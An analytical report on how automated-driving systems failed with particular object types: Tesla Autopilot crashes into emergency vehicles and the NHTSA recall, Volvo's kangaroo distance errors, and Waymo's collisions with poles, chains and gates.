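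In its closing analysis, NHTSA explains that when a disengaged driver meets something "outside of Autopilot's object or event detection response capabilities", the crash is often severe because neither the system nor the driver reacts appropriately. NHTSA gives obstacle detection and path planning as examples of those capabilities but does not name the objects that lie outside them.

The 211 crashes include the first-responder crashes that prompted the investigation, but NHTSA did not count those separately. It described two crashes, neither involving first responders. In July 2023, in Warrenton, Virginia, a Model Y traveling at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path, in a fatal crash. In March 2023, in North Carolina, another Model Y traveling at highway speed seriously injured a child who had just got off a school bus. NHTSA concluded that an attentive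 driver could have seen both hazards in time to avoid the crashes or make them less severe.

Investigators then compared Autopilot with Level 2 systems from other manufacturers, partly by driving the cars. They judged Tesla an outlier because it combined weak checks on attention with a system that drivers could use very freely. When a driver nudged the wheel in the other systems they tested, lane centring paused and then resumed by itself. Autopilot resisted the movement and then switched off Autosteer, its steering function. NHTSA thought this could discourage people from taking part in the driving. This behaviour also helps explain the 111 crashes that followed an accidental override, in which the steering stopped but the cruise control stayed on. Investigators examined 55 of these crashes in detail, and in 43 of them the car crashed less than five seconds after the override. NHTSA also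 thought the name "Autopilot" added to the problem by suggesting that the driver was not in control.

This diagnosis applies to far more than fire engines, and NHTSA could establish the defect from evidence it already had. To find a defect in detection, the agency would have had to decide how reliably a Level 2 car must recognise a stopped emergency vehicle, and no federal standard covered that.

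### The recall and Tesla's objection

NHTSA presented its tentative conclusions to Tesla in a series of meetings from 16 October to 4 December 2023. Tesla decided on a recall on 5 December and filed it on 12 December. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), recall 23V-838 covered 2,031,220 cars built between October 2012 and 7 December 2023, all with Autosteer. Tesla described the defect as controls that "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in certain circumstances. Like Cruise and Waymo, Tesla did not report a cause. First-responder vehicles appear only in the report's chronology, as the reason NHTSA opened its evaluation.

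Tesla stated that it was issuing the recall to resolve the case, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis." Tesla had found nine warranty claims that might be related to the defect. NHTSA based its analysis on 467 crashes, so a manufacturer that looked for this problem in its warranty records would barely have noticed it.

The remedy was a software update with five parts:

- an option to switch Autopilot on with a single pull of the stalk, so that an accidental override of the steering also cancels the cruise control;
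- stricter attention checks when a car on an ordinary road approaches traffic lights or stop signs;
- closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on;
- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings;
- larger alerts, placed higher on the screen in the Model 3 and Model Y.

These measures all act on the driver and do not change what the car can detect, as one would expect since Tesla and NHTSA had defined the defect in terms of driver misuse.

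Tesla publicly defended Autopilot with crash statistics. EV inFocus' *Timetable for more affordable Tesla slips further* quotes its claim that customers are "far safer by having the choice" to use the system. In the last quarter of 2022, Tesla recorded one crash per 4.85 million miles with Autopilot on and one per 1.4 million miles without it. The crash rate without Autopilot was about 3.5 times higher, but the comparison mixes different kinds of road. Tesla designed Autosteer mainly for controlled-access highways, where crashes per mile are rarer with or without the system.

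### What Tesla learns of a crash

Tesla's figures also depend on what its cars report. A car can send crash data only if it has a mobile connection and the impact has not damaged its antenna. NHTSA found that even then, Tesla largely receives data only from crashes that set off an air bag, a seat-belt pretensioner or the device that lifts the bonnet to protect a pedestrian. Only 18% of crashes reported to US police in 2021 set off an air bag. Pretensioners can fire without one, so Tesla may be able to learn of a somewhat larger share, but data from most ordinary crashes would still not reach it. NHTSA found crashes with Autopilot on that Tesla's data link had not picked up.

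The gap in Tesla's crash data matters less for severe frontal collisions than for minor ones, because severe ones usually set off an air bag. It affects Tesla's mileage figures both with and without Autopilot, because the company counts crashes the same way for each. Because of the gap, nobody, including Tesla, can calculate a complete crash rate for Autopilot from these data.

Tesla's crash list is longer partly because Tesla receives data directly from its cars, while most other manufacturers learn of a crash only when a customer files a claim. NHTSA acknowledged that this explains some of the difference but not all of it, so it did not base its finding on a comparison of counts. It gave more weight to how long hazards were visible and whether a driver could have avoided them.

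In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of Tesla's crash reports because the company had submitted many of them several months or more after the crash. The rules required a report within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

### The recall query

NHTSA closed the engineering analysis on 25 April 2024 and opened a recall query, RQ24-009, into the remedy the same day. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes of cars that already had the new software, none with a reported injury. NHTSA's 6 May letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), divides them into nine frontal collisions, six losses of control on slippery roads and five accidental overrides.

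The three crash types made up 45%, 30% and 25% of the 20 crashes after the remedy, compared with 45%, 31% and 24% of the 467 earlier crashes. The mix would stay this similar if the remedy had done nothing, but also if it had reduced all three types equally. With only 20 crashes, a moderate shift could also easily go undetected. To settle the question, NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the remedy, from which it could calculate crash rates.

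In NHTSA's early tests with the cabin camera obscured, technicians could not find a difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. In cars already on the road, the single-pull option was off unless the owner turned it on in a menu, and a driver could change the setting while the car was moving.

NHTSA also asked why Tesla had left two other updates out of the recall, one meant to reduce crashes on wet roads and the other to reduce high-speed crashes in turn-only lanes. The same question applies to the 2021 update for emergency lights. When a manufacturer fixes a weakness outside a recall, it does not file a public report describing the defect or how many cars have received the fix.

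Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* quotes Philip Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, saying that Tesla had attempted "the least possible remedy". His remark, made before the 1 July 2024 deadline for Tesla's answers, fits what NHTSA had found by then, but he had no crash rates to base it on either.

Tesla had updated 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of those recalled, by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). NHTSA appears not to have closed its recall query, although its eight-month target for such queries passed at the end of 2024. The query excludes FSD, which NHTSA is investigating separately.

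### Symptom or unmeasured gap

One reading of the case is that the underlying problem was drivers who had stopped watching the road, and who might hit a fire engine or anything else in their path. The 211 frontal collisions support this reading, since they include crashes with a crossing truck and a child on foot, and NHTSA found the same pattern of late or absent reactions in every Tesla model and hardware version. Emergency vehicles would still stand out, because they are among the vehicles most likely to be stopped in a motorway lane and crashes into them attract attention.

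The other reading is that the recall addressed the driver's failure and left the car's failure unmeasured. Each of the sixteen crashes required both failures. If all sixteen are among the 143 frontal collisions that investigators studied in detail, they make up about 11% of them. That share would be high if emergency and maintenance vehicles were 1% of the stopped vehicles that Teslas encountered, and unremarkable if they were 10%. There is no public figure to show which is closer, because NHTSA collected data on crashes but not on encounters.

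NHTSA asked Tesla and other manufacturers how their systems detect first-responder scenes, and it compared how Level 2 cars detect and respond to objects. But its closing analysis gives results only for steering and driver monitoring, not for detection by object type. After the recall, NHTSA's case page *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) had thirteen documents attached, including letters to Tesla and memos on confidential material, but no reply from Tesla.

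The first reading explains well why the drivers failed, but the evidence does not support the word "only". If the car had stopped for the fire engine, the driver's inattention would have been harmless. Tesla's update for emergency lights also counts against this reading, because a company would probably not have written special software for an object type that its cars handled as well as any other.

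According to NHTSA (2026), Tesla began replacing its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone in mid-2021, towards the end of the period in which the sixteen crashes happened. A detection rate measured on the car in the Culver City crash might therefore have little bearing on a car built four years later.

NHTSA has since examined detection more directly, but in poor visibility. Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) describes an engineering analysis that NHTSA announced in March 2026. It covers nine crashes in which FSD failed to alert drivers quickly in fog and other poor conditions because the cameras weren't detecting hazards, and it could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars. Tesla has told regulators that its newer software would have prevented three of the nine crashes. To know that, Tesla must have somehow compared the newer software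 with the recorded circumstances of each crash. The same comparison on the sixteen emergency-scene crashes would have shown whether the 2021 update worked, but NHTSA published no such comparison.

### Testing when a driver is the safeguard

With a Level 2 system, the crash rate for an object type is the rate at which the system misses the object multiplied by the rate at which the driver then fails to step in. Suppose Teslas hit one in every 10,000 stopped emergency vehicles in their path. The system might miss 10% of them, with drivers failing to react to 0.1% of those misses. Or it might miss only 0.2%, with drivers so used to its success that they fail to react to 5% of the misses. The crash rate would be the same, although the first case reflects poor detection and the second reflects drivers trusting the system too much.

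Two driver assistance systems can hit stopped emergency vehicles equally often even if one misses far more of them, because drivers usually intervene. In 10,000 encounters, if one system missed 1,000 vehicles and drivers intervened 999 times, and another missed 20 and drivers intervened 19 times, each would crash once. Counting the interventions would distinguish the two systems. Cars record when a driver brakes, so a developer could search its logs for hard braking near stopped emergency vehicles. Some of those drivers would have braked before the system had a chance to, so the developer would need to replay the sensor data and check whether the software would have responded. Outsiders don't have these logs, and NHTSA listed no consumer complaints when it opened the Autopilot investigation.

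Slice coverage for driver assistance therefore means scoring the software's detection of each object type without counting the driver's interventions as successes. If a developer passes a test whenever the driver prevented a crash, the results won't show what the software missed. A robotaxi has no driver to compensate for missed detections, and NHTSA raised emergency scenes again in a July 2026 letter on robotaxis.

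Driver monitors also need separate tests for different conditions, because one that works with bare eyes in daylight may fail with sunglasses or a covered camera. NHTSA's technicians found no improvement after the recall when the camera was covered. In September 2026 Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois wrote to the Transportation Secretary about 43 videos, found by NBC News, that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. He asked whether NHTSA had evaluated Tesla's safeguards with the camera blocked, in poor visibility, and with drivers who use sunglasses or hats to defeat the monitor, according to the Turkish news site Haberler.com (*ABD'li vekilden Tesla'nın Autopilot ve FSD sistemlerine ilişkin NHTSA'ya harekete geçme çağrısı*).

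## Kangaroos and other animals: errors in judging distance

In June 2017 Volvo's Australian subsidiary told the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) that kangaroos were causing problems for a system it was developing to brake for large animals. David Pickett, its technical manager, said a kangaroo in mid-jump "actually looks like it's further away" and then looks closer when it lands. Volvo said the software misjudged distance because it used the road surface as a reference point. The Tesla and Ford crash records, by contrast, do not show which step in the software failed.

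### From moose to kangaroos

Volvo developed the technology in Sweden, where drivers report about 47,000 collisions with animals a year. In February 2013, Volvo executive Hakan Abrahamsson said the system would "of course" be able to detect kangaroos and only needed calibration, according to GoAuto's *Volvo readying roo recognition* (2013). Volvo safety engineer Martin Magnusson was more careful in CarAdvice's *Volvo Animal Detection*, an interview from around the same time. He expected the first version to detect only larger animals such as moose and cows, which cause the worst injuries to people in the car. Adding kangaroos would require data from Australia, and he regarded them as one of his team's hardest problems because, unlike pedestrians, they jump, and the image processing has to allow for that.

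In late 2015 a Volvo team travelled to the Tidbinbilla Nature Reserve near Canberra to film kangaroos. Volvo said its earlier research had involved moose, reindeer and cows, and that kangaroos were smaller and more erratic. Eighteen months later it still had no reliable way to detect them, according to the World Economic Forum's *Kangaroos are confusing self-driving cars* (2017). Pickett also said in The Truth About Cars' *Defiant Kangaroos Stand Firmly in Path of Soulless, Self-Driving Future* (2017) that kangaroos are hard to recognise because their shape differs when they sit, stand or move.

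According to SiliconANGLE (2017), Volvo expected to solve the problem, and Kevin McCann, Volvo Australia's managing director, gave 2020 as the date. He described learning to recognise kangaroos as part of developing a driverless car, which did "not yet exist".

Some retellings exaggerate the episode, which involved neither a recall nor a series of crashes. Volvo's engineers noticed the error in XC90 prototypes, according to Just Auto's *Saving Skippy*, and the thousands of kangaroo collisions that article mentions are the national total for all cars and trucks. Gilboy's headline, *Volvo's Self-Driving Cars Can't Understand Kangaroos*, suggests a finished product, but Volvo's 2015 announcement described a driver aid that would warn an inattentive driver and then brake hard. Allianz's *The future is autonomous* dates the trials to 2017 and attributes the problem to the animals' sudden changes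 of direction, which is a different fault from the one Pickett described.

Volvo recalled 9,173 cars in Australia, from model years 2019 and 2020, over an emergency braking defect unrelated to animals. According to the government notice, headed *Volvo Car Corporation*, the cars' software lacked a piece of code, so the brakes might not trigger.

### How a jump changes the estimated distance

Besides using apparent size, software can estimate distance from a single camera by assuming that the road is flat and that the object stands on it. It finds the object's lowest visible point, such as an animal's feet, and extends the line of sight through that point until it meets the road.

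Suppose the camera is *h* metres above the road, its focal length is *f* pixels, and the feet appear *y* pixels below the horizon. The estimated distance is then *f* × *h* / *y*. If the animal is *d* metres away with its feet on the road, *y* equals *f* × *h* / *d* and the estimate is correct. If its feet are *z* metres above the road, the camera is only *h* − *z* metres higher than they are, and *y* shrinks to *f* × (*h* − *z*) / *d*. Software that still assumes the feet are on the ground therefore gets:

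estimated distance = *d* × *h* / (*h* − *z*)

If a camera is 1.4 metres above the road and a kangaroo is 30 metres away with its feet half a metre up, the estimated distance is 30 × 1.4 / 0.9, or about 47 metres. The jump moves the feet only about one degree in the camera's view. The error grows quickly with height. The estimate is 37 metres when the feet are 0.25 metres up and 105 metres when they are 1 metre up. At 1.4 metres the feet are level with the horizon, so the line of sight never meets the road.

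The estimate also changes during the jump. Suppose a car approaches at 100 km/h (62 mph) while a kangaroo crossing the road makes one jump of half a metre, which takes about 0.64 seconds:

| Time since take-off | Height of feet | True distance | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 39 m | 39 m |
| 0.16 s | 0.38 m | 35 m | 47 m |
| 0.32 s | 0.50 m | 30 m | 47 m |
| 0.48 s | 0.38 m | 26 m | 35 m |
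| 0.64 s | 0 m | 21 m | 21 m |

As the animal rises, the car gets 9 metres closer, but the estimated distance grows by 8 metres. As the animal comes down, the estimate falls by about 26 metres in a third of a second, as if the car were approaching at 80 metres per second instead of 28. An emergency stop from 28 metres per second takes about 39 metres, so at the top of the jump the software would calculate that the car had room to stop when it actually needed 9 more metres.

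FleetOwner's *Kangaroos, road chaos challenge driverless technology* (2017) reports that when the kangaroo landed, Volvo's system also placed it closer than it was. The formula does not predict this, because the estimate is correct once the feet touch the road. Pickett may have meant only that the animal looked closer than it had a moment earlier. But software that tracked the kangaroo and extrapolated from the false closing speed could briefly place it too near. Volvo has not published enough about its tracking to show which explanation is right.

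The flat-ground assumption is reasonable for cars. *Real-time Prediction of Automotive Collision Risk from Monocular Video* (2019) uses it to estimate the distance to vehicles, noting that the rear of a vehicle must meet the ground. Slopes and movement of the car's own suspension also cause errors. According to *Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation Framework for Vehicle Safety Systems* (2026), a pitch of 2 degrees can change the estimate by more than 10% at typical following distances.

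A neural network can learn the same weakness without anyone programming the formula. In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) pasted cars into road scenes at different heights and sizes and recorded how far away a network called MonoDepth placed them. When they moved a car up the image without shrinking it, the network placed it further away, much as if they had also shrunk it. When they shrank the car but kept its point of contact with the road fixed, the estimate did not change. The network had learned to rely on where an object meets the ground, even though it could also have used apparent size.

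They also pasted in a dog and a fridge, which were absent from the training set. MonoDepth did not reliably detect either, and its depth map showed flat road where they stood. A network of this kind may therefore miss an unfamiliar animal altogether, even one with its feet on the ground. Van Dijk and de Croon tested one network and left open whether others behave the same way, so their experiment offers only a possible explanation for Volvo's error.

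### Which sensors avoid the error

Radar and lidar measure distance directly, so their readings don't depend on whether the animal's feet are on the road. Two cameras mounted side by side can also calculate distance from the difference between their views. Estimating distance from the animal's apparent size doesn't depend on the feet either, but the estimate can be wrong because a young kangaroo is much smaller than an adult. An infrared camera can detect a warm body in the dark but can't measure distance by itself. Magnusson told CarAdvice that Volvo had considered infrared and rejected it because of its cost and its poor performance in heavy rain.

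Volvo's kangaroo system combined a camera with a radar, which should have measured the distance correctly. Volvo has not explained why it did not. The software may have failed to match the two sensors' readings. If the radar registers an echo at 30 metres and the camera places an animal at 47 metres, the software could treat them as two objects, each detected by only one sensor. If the system requires both sensors to agree before braking, as Tesla's emergency braking does, the car would then not brake. Alternatively, the radar echo may have been too weak to use.

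Lidar would give the software a second direct measurement of distance, but it is expensive. *Physics-Grounded Monocular Vehicle Distance Estimation Using Standardized License Plate Typography* (2026) puts an automotive lidar at $500 to $5,000 and a camera at $20 to $50. Smy reports in *Volvo drops safety tech it said could reduce serious crashes* that Volvo fitted lidar to its EX90, which reached Australia in 2024, then dropped it for 2026 and ended its contract with the supplier.

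### Research on detecting animals

Studies of animal detection mostly address recognition, the step before estimating distance. *Computer Vision for a Camel-Vehicle Collision Mitigation System* (2023) provides a public set of camel images from Saudi Arabia, annotated in two standard formats. The annotations mark where each animal is in the image but not how far away it is, so the set could be used to train a detector but not to reveal Volvo's error in judging distance.

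*Computer Vision based Animal Collision Avoidance Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) used a detector trained on COCO, a collection of 328,000 everyday images, and tested it on dashcam clips from India, the United States, Australia and elsewhere. COCO has categories for horses, cows and zebras but none for kangaroos, so the detector can detect a kangaroo only by labelling it as something else. The wrong label might be enough to trigger the brakes, but it would be a poor basis for estimating the animal's size or predicting its movement.

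In *CHARM3R*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a vehicle detector on simulated images from a camera at car height, then tested it with the camera 0.76 metres higher. Its score on a strict measure of how well it found and placed objects in three dimensions fell from 54 to 7 out of 100. Supplying the true distance raised the score to 39, a larger gain than correcting either of the other two position coordinates, so misjudged distance was the main cause of the drop.

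Their remedy averages two distance estimates, one from the ground plane and one that a network learns directly, because a change in camera height shifts them in opposite directions. This would probably not help with a jumping kangaroo. In their simplified model, both estimates depend on how high the object appears in the image, and a jump raises the animal's body along with its feet, so both would be too long. The two 2026 papers on distance instead use the lettering on licence plates, whose size is known, so their method does not work for animals.

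### What tests on moose could not show

Kangaroos are a rare object type only for developers working outside Australia. Volvo's 2015 announcement cites an estimate by the National Roads and Motorists' Association, an Australian motoring organisation, of over 20,000 kangaroo strikes a year, costing more than A$75 million in insurance claims. Articles from 2017 give about 16,000, which looks low because FleetOwner reports that the insurer AAMI alone attributed 88% of some 20,000 animal claims in 2015 to kangaroos, or about 17,600. Drivers can also crash while trying to avoid an animal. GoAuto cites an Australian study of crashes from 1990 to 1997 in which 42% of animal-related road deaths involved evasive action.

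Selling a car in a new country extends its operational design domain even if its software stays the same. A moose walking across a Swedish road keeps its feet close to the ground, so *z* is near zero and the flat-ground estimate is nearly right in every test. Testing with a thousand more moose would have increased confidence in the estimate without revealing its weakness. Scoring the results by species would not have revealed it either, as long as every species in the test walked.

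A developer could have found the problem by listing the assumptions behind the distance estimate and searching for cases that break them. A deer leaping over a fence also breaks the assumption that the animal is on the ground, and a simulation can place any animal half a metre above the road. Magnusson had mentioned around 2013 that kangaroos jump, so Volvo knew of the difficulty before it went to Australia. The trials were still necessary to find out how large the error would be, how the software would respond to it, and how many shapes the detector had to learn.

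Volvo discovered the error in a trial, before it offered kangaroo detection to customers. It had meanwhile put large-animal detection into production cars, with narrow limits. According to Volvo Cars' *Detecting obstructions with City Safety*, a manual page on its emergency braking, the function works best when an animal is standing still or moving slowly and the camera sees it directly from the side. The page lists running animals among those the system may miss. A hopping kangaroo or a bolting moose is therefore outside the system's stated abilities because of its speed alone.

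The current limits are similar. A newer manual page, Volvo Cars' *Detection of surroundings and traffic*, lists animals' size and speed among the factors that can prevent identification. Volvo does not appear to have announced a working kangaroo detector since McCann's 2020 target passed. In August 2026, a release on Volvo Cars' *Press & Media* page announced an alert that warns other drivers when one car detects a large animal ahead. The release lists Europe, the United States and Canada as places where the alert will be available, but does not list Australia.

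### A cat and a dog in San Francisco

Magnusson set his priorities by the danger to people, so he told CarAdvice that cats and dogs were "not an issue" for his work. That makes sense for a driver aid meant to prevent injuries, since the driver can still stop for a pet, but a robotaxi has no driver to do so.

In late 2025 a Waymo robotaxi ran over and killed KitKat, a cat well known in its San Francisco neighbourhood. Video shows that the cat stayed under the stationary car for several seconds before the car pulled away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026). A woman was crouching beside the car, trying to coax the cat out. Weeks later another Waymo hit an unleashed dog in the city.

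The flat-ground error probably does not explain the cat's death, because Waymo's cars carry lidar and the cat was underneath the car, where its exact distance hardly mattered. For the car to stay put, its software had to detect the cat as it went under, keep it in memory while it was out of sight, and treat it as a reason not to move. The video cannot show which of these steps failed, and Waymo does not appear to have published what the car detected in either collision.

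Critics said a human driver would easily have noticed that something was wrong. The driver could not have seen the cat either, but could have seen the woman. Tests for this situation would therefore need to include a person crouching beside a stationary car, as well as cats. This matters for human safety too, because a toddler could crawl into the same place.

No regulator appears to have opened an investigation or sought a recall over the cat or the dog. An animal's death does not by itself trigger a five-day crash report to NHTSA. But NHTSA did open an investigation after a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries. Waymo said its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph after the child came out from behind an SUV. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that California's Department of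 Motor Vehicles later ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, but that order followed encounters with construction zones.

Elon Musk, whose company Tesla also operates robotaxis, called Waymo's cars "pet destroyers" in October 2026 while promoting an update meant to detect animals at night, according to Price (2026), in *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’ as robotaxi rivals clash*. A count of dead pets can't show which company's cars handle animals better, because a fleet that drives more miles will encounter more animals. A fair comparison would need the number of animals each fleet encountered in its path, by size and lighting, and the share it hit.

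## Poles, gates and chains: objects detected but not avoided

On 21 May 2024 an empty Waymo robotaxi on its way to pick up a passenger pulled over in a Phoenix alley and hit a wooden utility pole. Waymo's software had detected the pole but given it a low damage score. Waymo has not defined this score publicly, but it presumably reflects how much harm a collision with the object would do. The company's account gives no indication that the software misjudged the distance to the pole, as Volvo's software did with kangaroos. Between December 2022 and December 2024 Waymo's cars also had at least 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, some of which the cars had clearly detected.

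### Four conditions in a Phoenix alley

In June 2024 Waymo recalled the software and map in 672 vehicles. The filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), lists four conditions that had to hold together for a car to hit a pole or similar permanent object:

- the pole was within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface;
- the perception system had given the pole a low damage score;
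- the pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over beside it;
- there was nothing else near the pole that the car would have reacted to and avoided.

*Waymo updates software after robotaxi drives into telephone pole* (Wessling, 2024) describes an alley that met most of these conditions. Poles lined both sides, level with the road instead of up on a kerb, and yellow stripes marked the path for vehicles. A car may cross a painted stripe, so the stripes were not a hard edge. A car in the middle would have passed every pole, but the robotaxi moved towards the side to pull over. No other road users were involved, and Waymo mentions no other object that might have kept the car away. The filing does not give this pole's score, but it was presumably low, because Waymo listed the conditions after analysing the crash.

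The car hit the pole at 8 mph, a speed from which it could have stopped gently in about 2 metres. Late detection is therefore an unlikely explanation, because the car could have stopped even if it had first registered the pole at close range.

Waymo's Field Safety Committee began overseeing the analysis the day after the crash. The company installed new software between 29 May and 3 June, and its Safety Board decided on the recall on 5 June, 15 days after the crash. By 6 June every car also had a new map, which added hard edges beside poles. Waymo described the software change only as an improvement in how the system responds to poles.

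### Why the planner needs a damage score

City streets are full of things a car can safely touch, such as plastic bags, dead leaves and overhanging twigs. Lidar also detects exhaust fumes and spray. If the planner treated all of these as solid, the car would keep stopping. The planner therefore needs to estimate how much a collision would harm the car and the object.

An invented example shows how the measure can cause a crash. Suppose the planner gives each option a cost and picks the cheapest. Stopping short of the chosen place costs 2 units, because the passenger has to walk further. Driving on costs the damage score of whatever is in the way:

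| Object in the way | Damage score | Cost of driving on | Cost of stopping short | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic bag | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | Drive on |
| Pole, scored correctly | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2 | Stop short |
| Pole, scored like a bag | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | Drive on |

The planner works correctly in all three rows. With the correct score, it would stop short even if it estimated only a 1% chance of touching the pole, since 1% of 1,000 is 10. With the wrong score, even a perfect measurement of the pole's position does not help. Waymo has not published how its planner uses the score. The planner may use a simple threshold instead of adding up penalties, but a threshold would have the same weakness.

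The other three conditions explain why the error could stay hidden. Most utility poles stand behind a kerb, and the car keeps off the kerb whatever score the pole has. Suppose a test set has 10,000 encounters with poles, and in only 10 of them the pole stands on the drivable surface in the car's path. If the car hits all 10, it still passes 99.9% of the pole tests. The dangerous cases were those in which only the score kept the car away from the pole, so a test slice covering all poles would have been too broad to reveal the fault. The recalled software dates back to March 2022, but Waymo does not say whether the faulty scoring is that old.

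### Koopman's question

Philip Koopman asked on his blog Safe Autonomy how a low score for utility poles could have "made it all the way through peer reviews, simulation, and road testing". He guessed that the car would have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, but failed because it was pulling over and there was a pole in the supposedly safe stopping area. He concluded that safety tests must cover every mode of operation, including the less common ones.

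Koopman also suggested that the car correctly classified the object as a utility pole, but that a software setting marked all utility poles as acceptable to hit, not just those in this alley. He labelled the idea of one wrong setting per object type as speculation. Waymo's wording fits it only loosely, because if every pole had a low score, Waymo would hardly have needed to list the score as a separate condition. Another possible explanation is that a network estimated each object's score from its appearance and got some poles wrong but not others.

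Koopman was firmer in claiming that there was no mapping error and that the new map is only a workaround. But Waymo told Gizmodo that the recall addressed "a mapping and software issue", and it wrote in its filing that the map updates ensured that the map met Waymo's own specifications near poles, which implies that the old map did not. Koopman's broader point still holds, because a car that detects a pole should not need a map to avoid hitting it. Cities and builders also put up poles after a company has mapped the street.

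His question is hard for Waymo mainly because the company could have found the fault without a crash. The cars pass utility poles all the time, and the software presumably scores each one. Engineers could have searched recorded drives for poles with low scores, including poles behind kerbs, where the score made no difference to the driving. That search would have found the fault whether it affected all poles or only some. Unlike a test that counts collisions, it would not have needed all four conditions to occur together. Waymo has not disclosed whether it had ever run such a search.

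### Sixteen collisions with barriers

Waymo filed its recall over chains and gates on 12 May 2025. It covered 1,212 vehicles running software released before 7 November 2024. NHTSA had asked about seven collisions between 4 December 2022 and 25 April 2024, and Waymo gave the agency information on nine more between 28 February and 11 December 2024. None of the collisions caused an injury.

Waymo's filing does not specify whether the cars failed to detect the barriers properly or detected them and responded badly. The two cases can be roughly separated using the individual crash reports, which Waymo wrote and NHTSA publishes without the exact day or place.

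Some of the barriers were simply hanging across the way:

- In March 2023 a car leaving a San Francisco car park at 2 mph ran into a chain strung between a road sign and a temporary pole, and pulled the sign down, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-5318* (2023).
- In November 2023 a car touched a chain that closed off part of a car park in Tempe, Arizona, also at 2 mph, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-6838* (2023).
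- In April 2024 a car turning into a car park in Santa Monica at 11 p.m. did the same at 4 mph, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-7729* (2024).
- In May 2024 a car hit a chain at the entrance to an Arizona State University car park, described in NHTSA's *Report 30270-7936* (2024), and another hit a rope in Phoenix, described in NHTSA's *Report 30270-7947* (2024).

Other cars tried to get through closing gates. One was leaving a Phoenix high school at 19 mph when its side mirror and sensors struck an automatic gate, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-6561* (2023). At a Scottsdale apartment complex, a gate caught another car's rear corner, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-7058* (2024). A vehicle was towed after each of these crashes. A third car hit a closing gate in Los Angeles in the rain at 10 p.m., according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-7308* (2024).

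The total of 16 is probably slightly too low. NHTSA's *Report 30270-6854* (2023) describes a closing gate that touched a Waymo in Tempe in November 2023. That report is not on the list NHTSA sent to Waymo, and it predates the nine collisions Waymo added.

### Why a chain is hard to detect

A lidar scans in rows of laser pulses that spread apart with distance, so a taut, level chain far away can fall between two rows along its whole length. The table is based on rows 0.2 degrees apart, a chain 2 centimetres thick and a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. Waymo's sensors will differ, but the pattern is the same.

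| Distance | Gap between rows | Chance that a row meets the chain | Thickness in the camera image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 14 cm | 14% | Half a pixel |
| 20 m | 7 cm | 29% | 1 pixel |
| 10 m | 3.5 cm | 57% | 2 pixels |
| 5 m | 1.7 cm | 100% | 4 pixels |

Even when a row of lidar pulses hits the chain, some pass through the links and reflect from the ground beyond. This leaves a thin line of points that may appear in one sweep and vanish in the next, and software that discards stray points from rain or dust could discard these too. A sagging chain crosses several rows, but each crossing is short. In the camera image, the chain is a faint line, often against asphalt of a similar colour.

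Maps are little help with chains, because a chain may be up only when a car park is closed. If the mapping car passed while the chain was down, the map shows an ordinary entrance. Waymo's remedy for poles would not work either, since a hard edge across the entrance would keep the cars out when the car park was open.

Thinness alone does not explain the collisions. All the cars that hit chains in these reports were travelling at 8 mph or less at contact, so they could have stopped within about 2 metres, and lidar can easily detect a chain at that distance. Either the software did not accept the lidar points as an object, or it treated the chain as harmless, or it detected the chain so late that the car was still slowing down when it hit. A low damage score could explain the second possibility, but Waymo has not linked the score to the barrier collisions.

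### Why a gate is hard to predict

A gate is large enough to detect easily, but it is harder to avoid because it moves. Suppose a car 4.7 metres long approaches an open gate at 10 mph, and the gate starts to slide shut at 0.3 metres per second when the car is 15 metres away. The car needs 4.4 seconds to get its rear bumper through, and in that time the gate moves 1.3 metres. If the car has less than that to spare on the gate's side, the gate hits it. A car that expected the gate to stay still would not detect the problem until it was beside the gate.

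The damage fits this explanation. According to NHTSA's *Report 30270-8602* (2024), an open gate at a residential community in Scottsdale began to close in August 2024 as a Waymo approached at 10 mph. The gate hit both passenger-side doors. From that speed, the car could have stopped gently in just over 3 metres.

In two cases, failed detection was not the only fault. In another Scottsdale collision that month, the car moved left and slowed in response to a closing gate, but the gate still touched a sensor, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-8357* (2024). In December 2024, a Waymo in Los Angeles stopped correctly at a lowered gate arm. The arm rose to let another vehicle through, and the Waymo then tried to proceed and hit it, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-9561*. A driver would know that such an arm often opens for one vehicle at a time. The Waymo detected the arm and initially stopped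 for it, but did not account for how it works.

### NHTSA's investigation

NHTSA had opened a preliminary evaluation on 13 May 2024, eight days before the pole crash. It covered an estimated 444 vehicles and 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024). Besides collisions with gates, it included collisions with parked vehicles, cars driving in opposing lanes with oncoming traffic, and cars entering construction zones. Waymo had reported the crashes, but NHTSA found other incidents in public sources. In some cases a test driver was on board, and the system disengaged just before the incident.

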